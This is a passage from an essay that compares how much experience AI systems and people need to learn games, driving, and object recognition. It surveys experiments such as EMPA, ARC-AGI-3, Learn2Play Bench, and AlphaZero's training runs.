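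Several of the same researchers built this idea into a program called EMPA, which Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tested on 90 simple video games. EMPA works in a repeating cycle:

1. It receives a list of the objects on the screen, their positions and their contacts. It doesn't have to find the objects in an image.
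2. It considers possible descriptions of the game. Each description states how every kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how the player wins or loses. EMPA uses Bayes' rule to score the descriptions by how well they explain what has happened so far.
3. It looks for kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch and makes plans to bring them together.
4. It simulates the future with the most probable description and searches for actions that lead to a win. It gives itself extra credit for reaching subgoals, such as picking up a key, and for getting closer to them.

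EMPA starts by treating all these descriptions as equally likely. A game with ten kinds of objects has more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible descriptions, but about 125 informative yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick out one. Most of EMPA's prior knowledge lies in the descriptions it rules out from the start. For example, objects can affect each other only when they touch, and only in one of 14 ways, such as destroying or teleporting each other. A game can end only when the number of some kind of object reaches zero.

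Three hundred people played the same games, 20 people to a game. They saw only coloured blocks, so they couldn't guess what an object was from its picture. Each player's score was the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per action. EMPA scored higher than people on about two thirds of the games and within a factor of ten on 79 of the 90. DDQN scored more than 100 times worse than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times worse on 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA progressed about as fast as the median person and finished all five levels in under 1,000 actions. DDQN needed 250,000 actions to finish the first two levels and never finished the rest.

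EMPA also depends on its built-in methods for exploring and planning. When the researchers replaced its deliberate exploration with largely random exploration, it failed badly on games that require a long sequence of correct steps before the player wins anything.

The test suited EMPA unusually well because the researchers wrote the games in the same description language that EMPA uses for its guesses. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in settings that match its assumptions less closely. EMPA also assumes that an interaction always has the same effect, while people can cope when the effect varies.

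Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about what EMPA shows. One objected that it isn't a deep learning program and so can't be evidence about deep learning's need for data. Another replied that if ordinary learning methods match people once they have good priors, much of the human advantage must lie in the priors. EMPA does show that a program with good priors can learn as fast as people, but people may learn in a different way, so their advantage may not lie mainly in priors. EMPA also doesn't show how a learner could acquire such priors for itself, because people wrote them.

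### Raising both learners on the same input

Researchers can raise a chick so that it sees only one object, which they can't do with a human baby. The psychologist Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and kept each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For a week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. Chicks become attached to the first object they see, a process called imprinting, and try to stay near it. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks spent more time near the familiar object, even when the new angle changed its image so much that the unfamiliar object was closer, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen in the first week.

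Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded 80,000 images from a camera moving around in it. They used the images to train vision transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge of space than convolutional networks. The transformers learned without labels, by treating images from the same third of a second as similar and other images as different. They then recognised the object from new angles as well as the chicks did.

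The chick and the network didn't receive the same amount of experience. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick sees 430,000 images on its first day, assuming that it takes in an image every tenth of a second and sleeps half the time. That makes about three million in a week, or 38 times as many as the network had. But the network went through its images 100 times, so it had eight million presentations, 2.7 times the chick's total. Neither figure gives an R, because the researchers didn't measure when each learner first reached the chicks' level.

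The test also gave the network help that the chicks didn't get. The researchers used labelled images of both objects to train a simple classifier that turned what the network had learned into answers. A version without labels still did significantly better than chance, but that is a weaker result than matching the chicks.

Better evidence that neural networks and chicks learn in similar ways comes from their mistakes. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, compared several kinds of network with data from 35 chicks. The networks that learned from the order of the images tended to succeed and fail on the same viewing angles as the chicks.

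Machines did much worse when they had to move around for themselves. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) put reinforcement learning agents in the virtual chamber for a million steps each and rewarded them for finding novelty. All of the chicks imprinted, but only 37% of the agents did, and 87% of the chicks recognised the object from new angles, compared with 5% of the agents. These agents had very small visual networks, so larger ones might have done better. The images alone were enough to learn to recognise the object, but a chick hatches with a drive to stay near a familiar object as well as an ability to learn from images. The agents lacked that drive, and a reward for novelty is a poor substitute.

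A chick's inborn knowledge can persist despite a great deal of contrary evidence. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised four chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. The chicks saw this thousands of times and never saw a normal case. When the researchers left the object hidden, all four still searched behind the screen where it had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a normal world. The sample is tiny, but each chick behaved this way over many trials. A learner with a flat prior and the same experience would have searched behind the other screen.

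Wood and colleagues suggest that some of this knowledge may come from learning before birth. Before the eyes open, waves of activity cross the retina, holding together and moving continuously as objects do. The developing brain also strengthens connections between cells that fire in close succession. In simulations, combining the waves with this way of strengthening connections produces networks that are already prepared for visual tasks. Evolution may therefore let the brain generate its own training data, which would take far fewer genetic instructions than encoding a finished expectation about objects.

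Researchers still disagree about how specific inborn knowledge is. According to *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025), nativists and empiricists both accept that genes supply priors. Nativists think these include knowledge of objects, shape, space and number, while empiricists think they are general-purpose and that the rest comes from experience. In the paper's experiments, transformers started out grouping objects by colour and learned to group them by shape, even in a virtual world with a single object. They failed to learn this when the camera could see only a limited range of views. The shape result favours the empiricists and the chicks' persistent searching favours the nativists, so both may be right about different skills.

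The closest human equivalent uses video from cameras worn on children's heads. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) says that children learn what words refer to from limited and poorly matched sights and speech, and do so better than the best large models that handle both images and text. Entrants in a related contest, the *EgoBabyVLM Challenge*, train a model on about 863 hours of this video and nothing else. That is roughly ten weeks of a child's waking life, so the model gets the same kind of input as a child but much less of it. Video also can't record touch or let the model choose where to look.

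### Was evolution humanity's pretraining?

When people point out how little data humans need, others often reply that evolution has already trained the human brain. Selection shaped it over hundreds of millions of years, so on this view a human lifetime corresponds only to the further training of a pretrained model.

Dwarkesh objects that the genome is far too small to store the brain's detailed wiring. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four chemical letters and so recordable in two bits. The whole genome would therefore fit in about 750 megabytes, while the weights of a leading AI model take up terabytes. Recording a single bit about each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times what the genome can hold. Most of the wiring must therefore come from growth and experience.

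This is a good argument against the idea that people inherit something like a pretrained model's weights. But evolution could still have contributed much, because a small amount of information can save a lot of experience. In the locked-door example, raising the prior on the true rule from 1/1,000 to 1/2 takes about ten bits and saves ten attempts. If each attempt raised the odds by only 1% instead of doubling them, the same ten bits would save about 700 attempts.

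Dwarkesh thinks evolution probably found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which define the errors that learning is meant to reduce. The LessWrong post considers several things evolution might have supplied. One is the brain's architecture, including whatever machinery it has for imagining the results of actions. Another is its learning rule, the method it uses to adjust connections. Nobody knows what this rule is, but the post argues that it probably doesn't explain much, because the biologically realistic rules that researchers have proposed don't beat the standard method on computers.

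Reward functions are a stronger candidate. People are born with drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, which affect what they pay attention to and learn from. Curiosity also helps machines. Agent57, a DeepMind program that rewards itself for finding new situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that most earlier programs made almost no progress. A curiosity reward can be simple to write down, so it could easily fit in a genome. Other human drives, such as social ones, may be harder to recreate. According to the post, Byrnes doubts that rewards explain much of the gap and attributes most of it to a kind of model-based learning that nobody has discovered yet.

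Dwarkesh also argues that evolution can't explain why models still need so much data after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI developers hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. The LessWrong post points out that a leading model can pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading its documentation once. The post's examples are of in-context learning, while Dwarkesh is describing training that changes the weights. A good prior has brought models much closer to people in in-context learning than in learning through training.

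### Learning to drive

In driving, the ratio of AI to human experience can change greatly depending on how the human's earlier life is counted. Estimates of the practice a teenager needs range from about 20 hours (Dwarkesh's figure) to about 30. According to the LessWrong post, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. The table is based on an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour and 88,000 waking hours in a 16-year-old's life.

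| | Hours of driving | Divided by 30 hours of lessons | Divided by 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 220,000 | 76 |
| Tesla | 330 million | 11 million | 3,800 |

Counting a person's earlier life lowers both ratios about 3,000-fold. Dwarkesh says that even then, the companies needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as a person did. The Tesla figure fits that estimate, but the Waymo figure doesn't.

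None of these is a proper R. The cars could already drive when they covered most of those miles, so the totals overstate how much driving the cars needed to reach a learner's level, and the companies don't necessarily train on every mile. But the totals also leave out the billions of simulated miles Waymo uses for training. Most of a teenager's 88,000 hours had nothing to do with roads, although during them the teenager learned to see, judge distances and predict what other people will do.

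Byrnes objected that no known algorithm could match a learner driver, even with the same earlier life. The post's author attributed this partly to the small computers in cars. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each. The brain has several thousand times as many synapses, though a synapse and a weight may not be equivalent. An image network can also use fewer weights because it reuses the same ones across the picture.

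Size can explain why companies don't sell cars with such a system, but it doesn't explain as well why nobody has demonstrated one, since a model too big for a car could still drive in a simulator. Byrnes rejects the claims that such a model exists but wouldn't fit in a car and that it would merely cost too much to run.

The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. If that means two years of nonstop driving, it is almost 600 times as much practice as a learner driver gets, but only a fifth of the hours a 16-year-old has been awake.

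## Testing people and AI on the same new task

Researchers can also give people and AI systems a task that neither has seen before. Both start with no practice at the task itself, and researchers can count the same thing for each, such as moves in a game. Three experiments from 2026 did this with language models and games, and earlier ones with image-recognition networks.

### Games without instructions

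In the 135 games of *ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules that the player has to learn along the way.

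The designers tried to make earlier knowledge as useless as possible. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, for example that objects persist and fall, and that some objects pursue goals. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, they treated the games as too similar.

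For each level that an agent completes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula:

level score = (human baseline's actions / agent's actions)²

If R is the agent's actions divided by the baseline's, the score is 1/R². An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. No level can score more than 115%. Later levels carry more weight, as in this invented game:

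| Level | Baseline's actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 5 |

The agent earns 1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 = 4.75 points out of 15, or 31.7%. On the four levels it completed, it used 170 actions and the baseline used 100, so R was 1.7. An agent that completed all five levels with an R of about 1.8 on each would get the same total. The score therefore combines how quickly an agent learned with how many levels it completed.

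At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, at 0.5%. An agent that matched the baseline on the first of five levels in every game and then got stuck would have scored 6.7%, so the models must usually have failed even the easy first level or needed far more actions than people.

### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each and the same information as the models. ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. Most attempts failed, even on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. People completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts at the public games (42%). All ten players solved the game r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35.

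ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the baseline. This made luck too important, because in at least one level an early blind choice decided whether a player could still reach the lowest possible count. ARC Prize then switched to the median of the players who completed the level. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would lower an otherwise excellent result less. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

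Counting only the people who finished a level makes humans look faster, because the median finisher is better than the median player. On the last level of the game bp35, for example, the human baseline comes from the slower of the two people who completed it, and the other 12 players are excluded. ARC Prize also revised or dropped games that fewer than two people could solve, which makes humans look faster too.

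Other conditions make people look slower. ARC Prize paid people $5 for each game they solved and nothing for saving actions, so they had little reason to think for a minute when they could find out by pressing a key. The median failed attempt lasted about six minutes, though players had 20 minutes before they were asked to finish. Many probably gave up on games they could have solved.

### Astra's two scores

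In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the private games used for testing released models, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. The harness passes input to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses OpenAI's memory system, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

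ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did extremely well at every setting when its earlier reasoning was available, but when it had only notes, even maximum effort didn't make up for the lost memory. The standard harness treats all models alike, so it is useful for comparing models from different companies. OpenAI's system seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because a person ten minutes into a game remembers much of their earlier thinking and doesn't have to rely on notes.

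In the maximum-effort run with OpenAI's system, ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average, which makes R for experience about 0.5. Once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even in games the models could solve.

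The comparison counts only actions that affect the game. It doesn't count reasoning between actions, for Astra or for people, but people had limited time and no financial reason to use fewer actions. Some of Astra's lead probably comes from reasoning its way to answers that people found by trying things. This is an advantage when each attempt is expensive or dangerous, but like the Atari programs that practised in imagination, Astra uses more compute to get by with less experience.

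Astra may also have had relevant practice. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers had trained models, deliberately or not, on large numbers of puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC tests. In one check, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours that numbers stand for in ARC puzzles, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. The private games in the new test were designed to differ from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but can't rule it out. If Astra did practise on similar games, its action count doesn't include that practice, just as a person's count doesn't include years of playing other video games.

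A harness can supply knowledge too. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of the public game tr87 without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. The harness's developers had worked on a few of the other public games. On bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. For tr87, engineers had done some of the learning for the model. This is less of a concern for Astra's result, because OpenAI's memory system is a general feature of its models.

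The games are also more clearly defined than most things people learn. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite goal. One model has scored 99.9%, so the test has almost no room left to distinguish later models.

### How close models come to people's discovery times

*Reason to Play*, from May 2026, used grid games with coloured blocks, like those used to test EMPA. Thirty-two people each played six games of nine levels while lying in a brain scanner. The paper counts twelve games, six for each of two groups of participants, but both groups played five of the same games, so there were only seven different ones. Eight reasoning models (language models trained to write out their reasoning before answering) also played, as did EMPA and two agents trained from scratch, DDQN and EfficientZero V2.

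The main measure is discovery time, the number of steps a player takes to win a level for the first time. The researchers compared each AI system's distribution of discovery times with people's using the earth mover's distance. If each distribution were a pile of earth, this would be the average distance the earth had to move to turn one pile into the other.

The researchers measured this on a logarithmic scale, so the distance depends on the ratios between step counts. Suppose people take 50, 100 and 200 steps on three levels, and an agent takes 100, 200 and 400. Each human count must double to match the agent's, so the distance is ln 2, or 0.69. If the agent took ten times as many steps as people on every level, the distance would be ln 10, or 2.3.

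The last column below converts the distances back into ratios. It assumes natural logarithms, which fit the medians in the paper.

| Learner | Distance from people | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (closest model) | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (furthest model) | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 22 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | 25 |

The distance doesn't show who was faster, so the paper also gives the median discovery time in each game. Averaged over games, this median was 65 steps for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 73 for people and 4,657 for DDQN. Much of DDQN's average comes from one game, Zelda, where its median was 23,940 steps and people's was 62.

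EfficientZero V2's result depends heavily on what counts as practice. Its distance of 3.22 includes time on three easier warm-up levels the researchers built for each game. Its average median is only 173 steps, about 2.4 times the human figure, probably because this count leaves out the warm-up.

Discovery times also exclude levels that a player never won. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 61 steps, fewer than people did, but it solved only 12 of 108 levels.

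People won 75% of their levels at least once. The best model by this count, DeepSeek V3.2, won 65%, and EMPA won 64%. But people moved on after 60 seconds whether or not they had won, while a model had to win a level twice in a row before it could try the next one. A model stuck on level 3 therefore counted as failing levels 4 to 9, which it never played.

Another table in the paper seems to count only the levels a model reached. By that count, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 87% and people solved 76%. This overstates the model's ability, because the levels it never reached were mostly later, harder ones. A fair figure for the model probably lies between 65% and 87%, so the experiment doesn't show whether people or the best model could solve more levels.

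The models also received help. For the main results, their instructions included a general description of grid games and hints about discovering rules. The models read a list of the objects' colours and exact positions, while people had to get this information from a screen. People had a minute per level, whereas the models had a limit on steps but none on thinking time.

Even so, the models had a lot to work out. In a run without the hints, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote about 12,000 characters before its first move, mostly to figure out which object it controlled. It moved up, saw that the dark blue object had moved up too, and concluded that this was its character. When the researchers switched off written reasoning, the share of levels it won fell from 65% to 18%.

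The models were worse than people at using what they had discovered. After their first win on a level, people needed a median of 32 steps to win it again, while the models needed between 45 and 88. The smaller models often repeated the route of their first win, including the detours.

### Twenty games with strange rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games with unfamiliar or deliberately counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work doesn't. Players see a description of the situation, choose from a list of actions and receive a score at the end of each attempt. They have five attempts at most games and ten at the five hardest, which count three times as much as the others.

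The human players were college students, and 21 to 30 of them tried each game. Scores in the table are percentages of a reference score, usually the best possible one. OpenCode and Claude Code are harnesses that let a model write and run programs. The slope is the average change in score from one attempt to the next.

| Player | Peak score | Average over attempts | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
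| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
| Best three people in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 5.54 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.62 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.30 |
| All people | 43.6 | 31.2 | 2.72 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people beat every agent, but people's and agents' scores are calculated differently. The top row gives the highest human score in each game, which comes from a different person each time. An agent's peak score is the average of its peaks in three separate runs. If those peaks were 40, 60 and 80, the agent would get 60, while three people with the same peaks would contribute 80 to the top row.

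Comparing average scores gives the opposite result. Opus 5.5 averaged 80.1, almost twice the 43.6 for all participants and slightly above the average for the best three people in each game. The human scores may understate what people can do, because the students received extra money only for the highest scores, so anyone far behind had little reason to keep trying. In a game about predicting a machine's output, the two best players tested the machine less and less, and neither tested it at all on the fifth attempt. The records don't show whether they had lost interest, felt confident or had some other reason.

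People also couldn't use code or AI tools. In the same game, an agent wrote a program to work out the machine's hidden rule and check that no other rule fitted, and got a perfect score.

Opus 5.5 has a higher peak score than Qwen 3.8 Max, but Qwen has a steeper slope, partly because it started lower and had more room to improve. The peak counts only a player's best attempt, so an uneven player will have a higher peak than a steady player with the same average. This helps explain why the best people have a higher peak than Opus 5.5 but a lower average. Choosing people by their peaks probably also raises their slope, because players tend to do best late in a series. Neither measure gives an R, which requires counting the attempts each player took to reach a fixed score.

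The agents learned from their attempts. When the researchers wiped an agent's memory after each attempt, the slope was only 0.42 with Kimi K3 and −1.08 with Opus 5. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same. These changes slowed some models much more than others. On these games, Opus 5's slope fell from 4.10 without the changes to 3.51 with them, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 4.90 to 2.23.

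In one of these games, the player chooses food for a king with hidden tastes. Opus 5 worked out which features he liked and found them on each new menu. In one run, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first item on the menu, even though the king had sometimes rejected it.

Li and colleagues suggest that people's best scores were higher because people explored more. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. The human figure comes from only 39 drops, so the difference could easily be chance. Individual runs do show agents settling on a plan too early. In a game about combining gems, one agent failed with a single combination, wrote itself a rule against a whole class of combinations, and then repeated a plan worth 426 points out of a possible 791.

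The harness affected scores here too. GPT-5.6 Sol peaked at 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and its slope rose from 3.71 to 5.66. Opus 5 peaked at 74.5 in OpenCode and 81.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Both differences in peak score are larger than the 2.5 points between the best agent and the best people. A result from one harness is therefore a lower bound on how well a model can learn, since a better harness might raise the score.

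### Learning to recognise new objects

Experiments with pictures make it easier to match what people and AI systems receive. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*, taught 12 people and six image-recognition networks to sort computer-generated objects into three made-up categories. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to give them something like an adult's visual experience.

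People and pretrained networks went through the same 36 training pictures six times and found out after each answer whether it was right. After every round, they took a test on 51 new pictures. By the end, people got 75.4% of the test pictures right, about the same as three older networks, which averaged 74.6%, and less than three newer ones, which averaged 83.1%. Guessing would give 33.3%.

Several choices affected the comparison. The researchers left out one person who did well from the start and four who didn't clearly improve, so the human average comes from only seven people. Including the four would probably have lowered that average. For the networks, the researchers used the best round instead of the last, because some networks got worse towards the end. People saw each picture for just 0.3 seconds, too briefly to study it.

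People and the networks also improved in different ways. Throughout, people did almost exactly as well on new pictures as on the training pictures, with an average gap of 0.2 percentage points. The networks had a gap of between 5 and 26 points. They first learned the individual training pictures, and only later what the members of each category had in common.

In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran a much larger test. Seventy people learned to tell apart 64 pairs of unfamiliar objects, with 100 different pictures for each pair. People were right 75% of the time after about four pictures and 87% by the hundredth. The researchers compared people with 2,408 models. Each model combined part of a network pretrained on ImageNet, which stayed fixed, with a single layer that learned from feedback.

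Many of the models matched or beat people's average over all 100 pictures, but every model fell below it over the first five. So which learner is faster depends on the threshold, as in the invented game with crossing curves. People also varied a lot. Five of them beat the best model overall, averaging 92% to its 88%.

### How much the learners already knew

The systems that came close to or beat people in these experiments had a great deal of prior knowledge. The language models had been trained on an enormous amount of text, including text about games, and the image networks had been trained on labelled photographs. EMPA's designers had written knowledge into it. The tests therefore measure how quickly a learner picks up something small and new on top of what it already knows. Their counts leave out the earlier experience that people and AI systems draw on.

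Lee and DiCarlo's results show that a model's starting point can matter far more than its learning rule. The choice of pretrained network, and of which part of it to use, explained 99.8% of the variation in how closely the models' learning matched people's. The choice of learning rule explained less than 0.1%, but all seven rules were simple and behaved almost identically, so a very different rule might have mattered more.

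*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano et al., 2026) separates the effect of earlier training from the effect of learning during the game. The researchers built a small network that watches recordings of people playing ARC-AGI-3 games and predicts what each action will change. Because the network doesn't choose the actions, its score doesn't depend on how well it explores or plans. The researchers tracked 69 rules, such as a tile that rotates a piece when the player steps on it, and counted how many times each had taken effect so far. They considered a rule learned once the network's predictions of its effects stayed at least 80% correct.

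A version pretrained on recordings of other games, which kept updating its weights as it watched, learned 56 of the 69 rules, half of them within about 80 exposures. When the researchers switched off the updates, it learned only ten, so it hadn't simply known the rules in advance. A version that started with random weights and updated them as it watched learned about 34. Pretraining raised that number to 56, but the exposure count doesn't include the pretraining recordings.

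## Auditing the claim that game agents learn faster than people

In a version of *Learning to Play* dated October 2026, Plaat writes that DeepMind's program AlphaZero "learns much faster than human champions". He is comparing calendar time, since AlphaZero took days to reach a level that champions approach only after years of training. In the next paragraph, Plaat adds that AlphaZero's sample efficiency is low because it starts from scratch on every new game. Google DeepMind (2017) made a stronger claim about AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, saying it accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days.

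### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learns:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, it runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position to a new position, which the network evaluates. The search prefers moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it hasn't tried often.
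2. The program picks its move according to how often the search tried each one.
3. When the game ends, the program stores every position, along with how often the search tried each move there and who won.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict both the search's choices and the result. The next games use the adjusted network.

Step 4 makes this quantity as small as possible:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

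Here z is the actual result and v is the network's estimate of it. π is the share of the search that went to each move, and p is the probability the network gave that move. The last term discourages large weights. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% but the search tries it in 400 of the 800 simulations, training pulls the 10% towards 50%.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone, so the network learns by imitating a stronger player. The search also improves as the network does. Because the program's opponent is always as good as the program itself, the games progress steadily from easy to hard, which Plaat considers one reason self-play works so quickly.

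### What the training runs used

The table combines the AlphaZero figures with those for AlphaGo Zero from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues). GPUs and TPUs are chips suited to neural networks. The compute figures are estimates, explained below.

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero, chess | AlphaZero, Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 72 hours | 9 hours | 34 hours |
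| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 44 million | 21 million |
| Simulations per move | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| Chips playing games | About 6,400 TPUs (estimate) | 5,000 TPUs | 5,000 TPUs |
| Chips updating the network | 64 GPUs | 64 TPUs | 64 TPUs |
| Compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10^22 | 1 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^22 |
| Time to pass a top program | 36 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |
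| Knowledge supplied | Exact rules, a perfect simulator, a clear result, the board's symmetries | Exact rules, a perfect simulator, a clear result | Exact rules, a perfect simulator, a clear result |

AlphaGo Lee is the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, in 2016. Stockfish, a champion chess program, was already far stronger than any person.

The AlphaGo Zero paper gives the number of chips that updated the network but not the number that played the games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* calculates the second number from the playing time. At 211 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, 4.9 million games would take about 414 million seconds on one machine, so playing them in three days would have required 1,595 machines with four TPUs each.

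Published compute estimates are harder to reconcile. Epoch AI lists AlphaZero at 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, which probably covers only the updates to the network. The updates used about 2.9 billion positions, but the search evaluated far more. In matches, AlphaZero evaluated 80,000 chess positions a second on four TPUs. At that speed per TPU, 5,000 TPUs evaluate about 3.2 trillion positions in nine hours. A network of AlphaZero's size needs roughly 3 billion FLOP per chess position, which gives the 10^22 FLOP in the table. A Go position needs about 17 billion FLOP because the board has 361 points instead of 64 squares.

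DeepMind also trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days on 29 million games. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. That is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, probably for the 40-day run, and OpenAI aims only to be within a factor of two or three.

### A chess master's practice

In a 2007 study, the psychologists Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli asked 104 Argentinian chess players about their practice. Those who became masters needed about 11,000 hours on average to do so. The fastest took about 3,000 hours and the slowest about 23,600. Some players practised for more than 20,000 hours without becoming masters.

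At three hours a day, 11,000 hours of practice take ten years. If half of that time goes to half-hour games, the master plays 11,000 games. If the master makes 50 moves per game and considers 50 positions before each, the master considers about 28 million positions in total. The schedule, the number of games and the number of positions are assumptions, not findings from the study. The human compute figure uses Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second and counts only the hours of practice.

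| Basis | Chess master | AlphaZero, until it passed Stockfish | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 10 years | 4 hours | 1/22,000 |
| Games | 11,000 | 19 million | 1,700 |
| Hours of practice or play | 11,000 | 20,000 | 1.8 |
| Positions considered | 28 million | 1.4 trillion | 52,000 |
| Compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^21 | 1/9 |

AlphaZero learned 22,000 times faster than the master in calendar time, but it needed 1,700 times as many games. Plaat's claim is therefore right if speed is measured in calendar time but wrong if it is measured in experience.

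AlphaZero and the human masters needed surprisingly similar hours of play, because AlphaZero spent only about 40 milliseconds on each move and finished a game in around four seconds. It needed slightly fewer hours than the slowest master in the study. For chess, games are a better unit than hours, because a player can spend a second or an hour on the same position.

The compute ratio is the least certain. Across Carlsmith's main range for the brain, it runs from about 11 to 1/900, so AlphaZero could have used more compute than the master or much less. AlphaZero's total is low because its network is small, not because it learns much from each game. At an hour per game, a person would need 280 years of nonstop play to get through the roughly 2.5 million games that AlphaGo Zero had played when it passed AlphaGo Lee. Over that period, a brain would use roughly 600 times as much compute as AlphaGo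 Zero did. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* lists the compute a brain would use to play that many games as a possible milestone for AI development. A system would need roughly that much compute to learn Go if it were the size of a brain and needed as many games as AlphaGo Zero.

The thresholds also differ, and AlphaZero must have passed master level well before it passed Stockfish. If it reached master level in a tenth of the time, its R for games at that level would be 170, and it would be 220,000 times faster in calendar time. R is undefined beyond Stockfish's level because no person reaches it.

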